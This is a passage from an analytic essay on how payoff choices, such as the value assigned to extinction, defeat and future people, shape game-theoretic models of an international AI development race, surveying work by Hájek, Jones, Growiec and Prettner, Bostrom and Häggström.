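Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, shows that this argument fails even if all its premises are true. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected payoff as wagering outright. The same goes for wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. Even if you go for a beer instead, there is some chance that you will wager for God one day, so the beer has an infinite expected payoff too. Every action therefore has the same expected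 payoff, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

An infinite loss has the same effect in reverse. If extinction is counted as an infinite loss, building superintelligence tomorrow has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does banning it under a treaty that has a tiny chance of failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that an infinite reward from any other source, even a "supreme pleasure machine", would also undermine Pascal's argument. Similarly, any other route to extinction undermines the case for refraining.

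Treating extinction as an infinite loss violates the axiom of continuity. If a safe win is better than "nobody develops", and both are better than extinction, continuity implies that some risk of extinction is small enough to be worth taking for the win. The axiom is plausible for an individual's death, since people risk dying when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Someone who rejects it for extinction has to explain why everyone's death differs from one person's in kind and not just in scale.

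### Putting catastrophe first

A lexical ranking can give extinction priority without infinite numbers. Hájek discusses a rule from the philosopher George Schlesinger for breaking ties between infinite payoffs, which is to choose the action most likely to win one. Applied to extinction, the rule would be to choose whatever makes extinction least likely, and to consider other payoffs only if two choices make it equally likely. The ranking is called lexical because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

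Under a lexical ranking, a 1 percent risk of extinction is better than a 99 percent risk. In the LessWrong game, developing brings a risk of *p* whatever the rival does, while refraining brings that risk only if the rival develops. A state with this ranking therefore refrains if there is any chance that its rival will refrain too. It would do so even if *p* were one in a million, the rival were 99.9 percent likely to develop, and defeat meant permanent dictatorship. If the rival were certain to develop, both choices would be equally dangerous, and the state would develop to avoid defeat. The game is a Stag Hunt at every *p* between 0 and 1, but the players need almost no trust in each other to refrain.

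This ranking also violates continuity, so it shares the weakness of a strict precautionary rule, which gives up any benefit for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Almost every large decision slightly changes the chance of extinction, so two options would rarely tie exactly on that risk, and a government would hardly ever consider wealth or freedom.

Other repairs keep infinity but change the arithmetic. Hájek considers surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, so a coin toss for an infinite prize is worth less than the certainty of getting it. He argues that versions of the wager built on such numbers have other difficulties. Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, calls the results philosophically unsatisfying and unfaithful to Pascal, and proposes a theory of relative utilities to avoid the problem. A model of AI development need not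 be faithful to Pascal, but with surreal numbers the smallest change in the risk of extinction would still outweigh everything else.

A very large finite number avoids these problems. If *D* is −1,000, the state's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and it accepts a risk of up to about 0.1 percent, so it refrains alongside its rival even on the sceptics' forecast of 0.12 percent. A dispute between forecasts of 0.12 and 20 percent therefore doesn't require an infinite value, but the modeller has to justify choosing −1,000 rather than −100.

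### Disaster compared with defeat

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), the first formal model of an AI race, uses a finite scale on which disaster is worth 0. A team gets 1 if it builds AI successfully, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival succeeds. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

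Somebody always builds AI in this model, so the teams decide only how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

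*s* = *μ* / (enmity × *n*),

and the teams are completely safe if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams and *μ* at 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Payoff if the rival succeeds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% |

Despite its name, "enmity" measures how bad a team thinks losing is compared with disaster. An enmity of 0.1 could describe a team that hardly minds losing, or one that dreads losing but thinks extinction would be ten times as far below success as defeat. The graphs in the paper use enmities of 1 and 0.5, so disaster is never more than twice as far below success as losing is. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat should use a lower enmity, and would then expect a much safer race.

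The model is better known for its finding that information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams can also raise the risk. With five teams and no information, the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

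Roussel and colleagues present their scale as a departure from this one. They let *C*, the harm from losing control, rise above 1, the value of a safe win. They say that otherwise uncontrolled superintelligence would be no worse in the model than subordination to a rival. But their formulas give a completely subordinated state 0 and catastrophe −*C*, so catastrophe is worse than subordination at any *C* above 0. Raising *C* above 1 makes the gap between catastrophe and subordination larger than the gap between subordination and a safe win.

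The two scales cover the same range. If the winner takes everything, enmity = 1/(1 + *C*), so a *C* of 1 is the same preference as an enmity of 0.5, and a *C* of 9 the same as an enmity of 0.1. The LessWrong example, with 1 for victory, −1 for defeat and −9 for catastrophe, corresponds to a *C* of 4 or an enmity of 0.2. The models reach different conclusions partly because they offer the players different choices and partly because they use different values on the same underlying scale.

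### What people pay to stay alive

None of these models gives a reason for preferring one number to another. Economists have looked for such a reason in the risks people already take with their own lives, such as accepting a dangerous job for higher pay. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is about $250,000 for each year of life, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. This avoids part of the circularity, because the number comes from risks people have actually taken.

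Jones then needs to know how much people would gain from the wealth AI might bring. This depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility (an economist's word for payoff) is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When *γ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit.

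In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Running it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth. A year of life starts out worth six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. When *γ* is 2, it reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent.

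If the risk is 2 percent a year, the break-even value is five. This is already below six, so society should stop the AI immediately, whatever *γ* is. Jones says that both annual risks are "completely made up".

In his second model, he drops the annual risk and asks how large a single, immediate risk of extinction people should accept. The alternative to AI is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

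| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These are risk thresholds, like the 10 percent in the LessWrong example. A threshold of 35 percent means extinction is about twice as bad as success is good, and a threshold of 4.9 percent means it is about 19 times as bad.

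The ceiling explains the gap between the first row and the others. With *γ* at 2, if death is worth 0 and today's life is worth 6, even infinite consumption would be worth only 7. People would be risking 6 to gain at most 1, so if life without AI stayed as it is today, they should accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven. Jones's figure of 7.1 percent is half of that, because ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a *γ* above 1.

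In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, so the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even when *γ* is 3. Two modellers could therefore agree about *γ* and the risk of extinction but still construct different games, because one expects AI to cure diseases and the other expects it only to make people richer.

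Two governments could also agree on the risk of extinction and disagree about whether to develop AI. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By his formula, if *γ* is 2, a country whose people consume half as much as Americans should accept a risk of up to about 14 percent for infinite consumption, twice what Americans should accept. If both governments forecast a risk of 10 percent, the poorer one would want to develop even if its rival refrained, and the richer one would not.

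### How far the numbers stretch

The value of a year of life is disputed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether pausing science could be worthwhile, also uses logarithmic utility but sets the value of a healthy year at 2, compared with Jones's 6. In Jones's first model, the lower value would justify running the AI for 80 years at a risk of 1 percent a year, for a total risk of 55 percent. At 2 percent a year, where Jones would stop immediately, it would justify 30 years, for a total risk of 45 percent.

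A more basic problem is that these values describe how people treat the risk of their own death. Jones acknowledges that his calculation does not distinguish a 10 percent chance that everyone dies from the certainty that 10 percent of people die, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think the first is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an evolutionary reason for treating the two differently: a population can replace individuals who die unless everyone dies.

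Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their main case assumes a *γ* of 1.5 (they write it as *θ*), annual growth of 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it, and a discount rate of 3 percent, so each year counts for about 3 percent less than the one before. Under these assumptions, a benevolent planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The planner should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years later. The two limits are nearly equivalent because, at that discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future.

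The figure of 0.28 percent is far stricter than anything in Jones's table because Growiec and Prettner assign a value of 0 not only to death, as Jones does, but also to a life at the minimum level of subsistence. The acceptable risk then depends on how far above subsistence people live today. Their table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like an annual income in dollars divided by a subsistence level of one dollar a year.

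On that assumption, people are already very close to the ceiling, so they have almost nothing more to gain from AI. The assumption also makes a year of life enormously valuable. The last two columns below follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

| *γ* | Acceptable risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value were 6 |
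|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

With Jones's value for a year of life, the acceptable risk in the main case would rise from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. A planner who put the danger at 15 percent, as Roussel and colleagues do, would then develop AI if the rival refrained. Growiec and Prettner are right that a higher *γ* makes people more cautious, but their claim that AI must be almost completely safe depends on a year of life being worth hundreds of years of consumption, which nothing in people's behaviour suggests.

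The benefits can also be infinite. When *γ* is 0.7, fast growth can make a future with AI infinitely valuable. If the future without AI has a finite value, the planner should develop AI at any risk of extinction below 100%. If the planner is patient enough, both futures are infinitely valuable, and the paper lists the two choices as "not comparable".

A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent risk rather than go without AI, but would also give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That sacrifice is less strange than it sounds, because consumption growing by 30 percent a year makes up the loss in about eight years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this conclusion is much less sensitive to the zero point. If today's consumption were only 50 times subsistence,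 the planner would still give up about 75 percent.

The choice of *γ* is harder to settle. Economists estimate it from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance, and Growiec and Prettner admit that it isn't obvious how such decisions relate to a willingness to risk extinction, which they call "uncharted territory". Ordinary decisions also involve modest changes in income, so economists can learn little from them about whether a 55-fold rise in consumption would feel like a small improvement or a transformation. In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk is 5 percent if it feels like a small improvement and 35 percent if it feels like a transformation.

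Both papers calculate what a benevolent planner should do. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decision. They think these people's public statements and careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk. A matrix meant to predict what those people will do needs to use their tolerance for risk, even if it is reckless.

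## What the payoff counts: collapse, extinction and future people

The acceptable risks that Jones and Growiec and Prettner calculate all concern extinction. The "catastrophe" cell of a matrix usually covers other disasters too, and people rank them differently. Four are worth separating:

- Collapse with recovery: industry and government fail and perhaps most people die, but the survivors eventually rebuild something like today's civilization.
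- Collapse without recovery: some people survive, but their descendants never rebuild.
- Permanent loss of control: people live on, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems decide what happens to the world and nobody can ever take that power back.
- Extinction: nobody is left.

Permanent loss of control is the hardest outcome to rank, because some people would prefer it to any collapse that kills billions, while others think it could be worse than extinction. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* argued that a near miss at alignment could leave huge numbers of people in servitude they can't escape, for example if the powerful align AI to themselves.

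Suppose a modeller thinks an AI beyond human control is as likely to kill everyone as to rule over them. Extinction is worth −9 and winning is worth 1, as in the LessWrong example. If life under the AI is worth −1, the average for the cell is −5 and the risk threshold is about 17 percent. If it is worth −20, the average is −14.5 and the threshold is about 6 percent. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how bad extinction is can therefore still disagree about whether to develop it.

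### Peace, a terrible war and the end of humanity

How much worse extinction is than collapse depends mostly on whether future people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for about another billion years.

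With today's population of about 8 billion, the numbers are:

| Who counts | From peace to 99 percent dead | From 99 percent dead to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7.92 billion lives | 80 million lives |
| People now alive and future people | 7.92 billion lives | 80 million lives, plus every future life |

In the first row, the first step is 99 times as large as the second. For the second row, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. With that figure, the second step is more than a million times as large as the first.

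This assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. If their chance of recovery is only 90 percent, the war also carries a 10 percent chance of losing nearly all those future lives, which makes it about a tenth as bad as extinction. A collapse without recovery is almost as bad as extinction, because a population of one million, each living 50 years, would add up to only 20 billion lives over a million years, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe, which combined extinction with a collapse lasting a million years, makes sense if future lives are counted this way.

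### Do people who may never exist count?

Parfit's comparison separates two views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. On this view *D* is enormous, because counting 10 million billion lives instead of 8 billion makes extinction more than a million times worse.

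The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only the total matters, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, and few people accept that. The total view also gives great weight to a tiny probability of extinction. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only living people count, and 10 billion if Bostrom's future people count too. He hesitates to base a decision on either figure, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to the problems of Pascal's wager.

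The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off, so extinction is bad because of what it does to those who are alive when it happens. This keeps *D* within the range of ordinary disasters. But Parfit found that this view also has a serious difficulty, the non-identity problem. Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people exist than would have otherwise. Suppose developing AI leaves the people of 2250 with bleak lives that are just worth living. If everyone had refrained, those people would never have been born. Developing is therefore not worse for any of them, which makes it hard to explain on the person-affecting view why it was wrong.

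Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the payoff includes people not yet born. In a discussion of Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so if AI would save them, a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Michael Dickens replied that this holds only if future people are left out of the count, and Riggs agreed. On the total view, which includes them, a year's delay would lose a millionth of a future that could last a million years, so cutting the risk by just over one in a million would be enough. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, answered that the unborn are merely potential people, since present choices decide whether they will exist.

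Someone can give extinction extra weight without accepting the total view. Living people often want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and extinction would prevent both. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds this into an economic model in which having children partly makes up for a parent's own risk of death but not for the risk of extinction. In such a model, *D* is larger than the total loss from 8 billion separate deaths, even though it counts only the preferences of living people.

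### What refraining costs

Most of the matrices so far give 0 to the cell in which both sides refrain. This is harmless as long as the modeller remembers what the world gives up in that cell, such as medicines that AI might have discovered.

In the LessWrong model, *W* and *L* describe one state's gain and the other's loss. If safe superintelligence also brought medical advances worth 1 to each state, whichever state built it, winning would be worth 2 instead of 1, and losing would be worth 0 instead of −1. Catastrophe would stay at −9 and mutual restraint at 0.

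| *p* | Game without the medical benefit | Game with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
| 15% | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The risk threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, a race between the two is now worth 0.5 to each, so neither regrets it. Whether a modeller finds a dilemma at that risk therefore depends on whether they count the patients as well as the contest for power.

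Refraining also leaves other dangers in place, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one of them will cause human extinction and that safe superintelligence would prevent it. With extinction at −9, mutual restraint is worth −0.18, and the threshold in the original example rises from 10 to about 12 percent. With extinction at −1,000, the other dangers raise the threshold from 0.1 to 2.1 percent. As *D* grows, the prize matters less, and the choice becomes a comparison between two risks of extinction. Even someone who cares only about human survival should therefore accept some risk from AI if they believe that AI would remove a larger one.

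The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasoned this way when he said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI. He called this risk threshold his "Faust parameter".

### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the fullest case that refraining is harmful. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, emphasized future generations in his earlier work, but here he asks what would be best for people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics compare it to Russian roulette. He chooses surgery because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now living will eventually die too.

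His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability *p* therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97 percent. In the terms used earlier, a win adds 1,360 years and a catastrophe takes away 40, so *D* is only 3 percent of the size of *W*.

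The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33 percent. The result also assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. By Bostrom's formulas, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent. Someone who thinks that a life is more or less complete at seventy would set the threshold lower still. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

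The choice is rarely between developing AI now and never developing it, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also estimates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of these waiting times, without discounting. A yearly cut of 10 percent lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent after one year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
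|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses slowly, and it need not last long if the research progresses very fast. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after researchers have an AGI-capable system they can test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. In a matrix with only two choices, this policy counts as developing, even though it includes a pause when he thinks pausing does the most good.

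These waits are short largely because Bostrom simplifies 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the population a year, because most people are young enough to survive the next decade. Putting 0.8 percent into his formula lengthens the wait in the 20 percent column, with a yearly cut of 10 percent, from 8 months to about 11 years. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages. People would still die during the wait, but far fewer over the next few years than the model implies.

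Someone who cares only about human survival would wait much longer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers that build up in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's risk of extinction from everything else. If that other risk is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years.

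Bostrom does not claim that his paper settles policy. He warns that a pause could push development into secret military projects, let chips and algorithms improve until AI advances explosively when the pause ends, or become a permanent ban. He also notes that no single launch date is best for everybody. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable.

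### Replies to Bostrom

Many of the people who replied accept the arithmetic but question its inputs. One objection in the LessWrong discussion, which other commenters credit to the researcher Jan Kulveit, is that people alive now care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for others can favor hurrying as well as waiting, because people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake might hurry for their parents'. That answers the point about families but not the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis. He also said that the person-affecting view isn't his complete position, and that he was working out what one part of a wider view implies.

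Another commenter thought the answer was already settled by two assumptions, that humanity should gamble any amount on making the current generation nearly immortal and that only AI can do it. The second assumption is easier to challenge, because medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. One reader complained that the main models give this possibility no probability. Bostrom does examine a sharp fall in death rates as a variation and finds that it lengthens the best pause, sometimes by a lot. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

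The participants also disagreed about what governments value. One pointed to climate policy and to nuclear waste rules meant to protect people centuries from now. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on services for their current citizens and often leave debts to later ones. He thought "benefit existing citizens" describes governments less badly than "benefit all possible future people". He is probably right about budgets, but a government can discount future generations heavily and still care whether any exist.

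Häggström's chief complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom and to an essay by Dario Amodei, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept a 95 percent chance of death for everyone, or even 1 percent, in return for living to 1,000. He could be right, but nobody has tested whether people would accept those odds, and people who learned they were dying might answer differently.

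### Whose payoff is it?

All these calculations add up the interests of everyone alive, but the player in a matrix is usually a company or a state, whose payoff may leave out most of those people.

Suppose that companies A and B compete for a prize worth 10 to the winner. If one or both develop AI, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, which would reduce the payoff of each company's owners by 20 and that of everyone else by 2,000. The third number in each cell is the payoff of everyone else, who for now receive none of the prize.

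| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 7, −200 |
| **A develops** | 7, −2, −200 | 2.5, 2.5, −200 |

The companies are in Deadlock, so they face no dilemma, and no agreement between the two of them would help the public. A company alone in the market would accept a risk of up to 33 percent, because it weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20. Someone who added up all the payoffs would weigh a gain of 10 against a loss of 2,040 and accept a risk of about 0.5 percent.

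The gap narrows if the public shares in the benefits. In this example, the public would want a company to develop AI only if safe AI were worth more than about 222 to everyone else, over 20 times what the winner earns. Benefits that large are possible, since users often gain much more from an invention than its inventor does. ITIF's case against a ban depends on benefits of this kind.

States include more people in their payoffs than companies do, but not everyone. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths in a human extinction. This omission matters most when the benefits are also national, because people in other countries would then bear a risk that such a government has no reason to weigh, without sharing in the wealth or power.

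A leader's own interests can diverge further. In Bostrom's case, AI adds 20 years to each life. A leader with 10 years left stands to gain 20 years or lose 10, and so could accept a risk of up to 67 percent. A child with 60 years left should accept only 25 percent. Older leaders may, however, care about their grandchildren. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. He called this worrying because spreading safety techniques might encourage such actors to go ahead and might not reduce the overall risk.

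### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks it is wrong to take such a risk on everyone's behalf. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so a sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that an AI company takes a similar gamble with 8 billion people, except that nobody knows the odds and the company doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

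The taxi and surgery analogies differ mainly in the consequence of declining, which is a five-minute delay for the passenger and death for the patient. Judged only by life expectancy, a passenger with 40 years left should accept a risk of death of about one in four million to save five minutes, while Bostrom's patient should accept a risk of 97 percent. The taxi analogy understates what advanced AI might offer, as Häggström partly acknowledges. The surgery analogy leaves out consent, since a patient accepts the risk only for themselves, whereas developing advanced AI would impose it on everyone without asking.

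Consent is hard to apply here, though, because if every person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic approval through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it, and no existing institution could hold such a vote.

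He also warns against applying a risk threshold to one product at a time. A company that accepts a 2 percent risk of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and its competitors would do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction passes 50 percent with the 35th release. A matrix that treats development as a single decision leaves out this cumulative risk unless *p* covers the whole series.

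Häggström believes the companies are aware of the danger, and notes that in 2023 Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. He suspects they have several motives, including the belief that somebody else would build AI anyway, distrust of rival companies, confidence in their own engineers and ordinary commercial pressure. The first two are about what rivals will do, and a company could act on them even if it gave every human life full weight.

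### When replacement is not a loss

A few people would give human extinction a much smaller negative payoff, or none, if AI carried on in humanity's place. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), told the magazine that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

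Barnett takes a more moderate position. He puts most weight on people who are alive now and thinks it would be a tragedy if they died, whether through extinction or old age. But he does not particularly favour humans over AIs in the distant future. He expects advanced AIs to have complex goals and thinks satisfying those goals has moral value, even if they look bizarre to people.

On the total view, if a civilization of AIs would be as valuable as a human one, the loss from a takeover that kills everyone is 8 billion lives, without the 10 million billion that might have followed. This makes *D* more than a million times smaller, and close to its value on the person-affecting view. A takeover would then be less bad than a nuclear war that left no successors of any kind.

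That conclusion requires the AIs to have lives that matter, which nobody knows how to verify. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that even on Barnett's theory, some AI futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others. If so, losing control could still mean losing almost everything of value, because whatever system happened to take over would determine which future came about. Human extinction would also still kill 8 billion people, very few of whom share Sutton's view of what counts as survival.

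## How the modeller's preferences shape the matrix

Two modellers who agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can still draw different matrices, because each must also decide how bad the catastrophe would be. They also decide who the players are, what they can do and what to call their choices. Many of these decisions have more than one defensible answer, so a modeller who already favours racing or a halt may choose the answers that support that position, perhaps without noticing.

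### Four games from one forecast

In this example, which does not come from any of the papers, four modellers all put the risk *p* at 10 percent and score a safe win, *W*, at 1.

- An economist expects the winner's technology to spread, so losing is worth 0.5. The catastrophe the economist has in mind is severe but temporary, and scores −1.
- A defence official thinks defeat is as bad as victory is good, so *L* is −1, and scores catastrophe at −4.
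- A philosopher counts future generations and scores catastrophe at −29. The philosopher also thinks that both systems would fail for the same reason, so a second developer adds no danger.
- An engineer accepts the philosopher's −29 but thinks that a second system would raise the risk from 10 to 15 percent, which makes *k* 1/2.

| Modeller | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game |
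|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.35 | Deadlock |
| Defence official | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Philosopher | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 | Stag Hunt |
| Engineer | 0 | −2 | −3.5 | −3 | Harmony |

The economist's and the official's payoffs follow the LessWrong model. The other two use Conitzer's matrix, in which a rival's safe success neither helps nor hurts. In that matrix, *r* = 0.1 × (1 + 29) = 3.

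All four have calculated correctly, but they would give different advice. The economist would tell a government to press ahead, and the official would want a treaty with penalties. The philosopher would want inspections, so that each side could trust the other to hold back. The engineer would explain the danger to both governments and expect them to refrain without any agreement.

A better forecast might not resolve the disagreement, because the risk threshold is 50 percent for the economist, 20 percent for the official and about 3 percent for the philosopher and the engineer. If researchers established that *p* was 5 or 19 percent, the official would still want to develop alone, and the philosopher would still want to refrain if the rival refrained.

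A modeller can also choose the game first and then pick payoffs that produce it. With *L* at −1, scoring catastrophe at −8 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, while scoring it at −10 produces a Stag Hunt, and few readers would object to either number.

### Which choices evidence could settle

| The modeller's choice | What it can change | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Whether the payoffs include the public or other countries | Evidence about who decides, and a moral view of who should count |
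| Meaning of "refrain" | Whether the alternative is a slower race, a pause or a ban | Evidence about which agreements are feasible |
| Zero point | Whether the payoffs look like gains or losses | Nothing, since it is a convention |
| Value of catastrophe (*D*) | Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt | Mostly values, with some evidence about whether survivors could recover |
| Value of losing (*L*) | Deadlock or Prisoner's Dilemma, and how much trust restraint requires | Evidence about what a winner could do, and values about life under its rule |
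| Whether risks add up (*k*) | Stag Hunt or Harmony | Mostly evidence |
| Labels | How readers judge each choice | Nothing, since they are a convention |

Evidence is most useful for estimating *k*. Researchers can check whether systems from different companies share the same flaws, and whether companies test less when a rival is close behind. These studies would involve today's systems, so they could narrow the range for *k* but not determine its value for superintelligence.

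People often choose a player without saying so, by writing "we". An article in Time notes that the "we" who must sprint ahead usually means researchers in the West, or even those at one lab. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that a strategy may be available to someone outside that group. Suppose the United States would gladly restrict AI but thinks it can't, because China would go ahead anyway. China is then well placed to reduce the danger by proposing a mutual slowdown, which the United States would accept. An analyst who advises only the United States may never consider that move.

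The modeller also decides how large a step "develop" represents. One reader of Grace's essay pointed out that companies usually decide only whether to build a system 1 percent better than the best existing one. Most of these steps go well, and nobody knows which one would be fatal. A matrix for the next small step can be a Deadlock even if a matrix for all the steps to superintelligence is a Stag Hunt.

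Moving the zero point changes how a matrix looks but not which choices are best. If the defence official adds 1.3 to every payoff, both refraining is worth 1.3, developing alone 1.8, both developing 0.9 and refraining alone 0. A race between the two now looks like a moderate gain, although both players would still prefer that both refrain.

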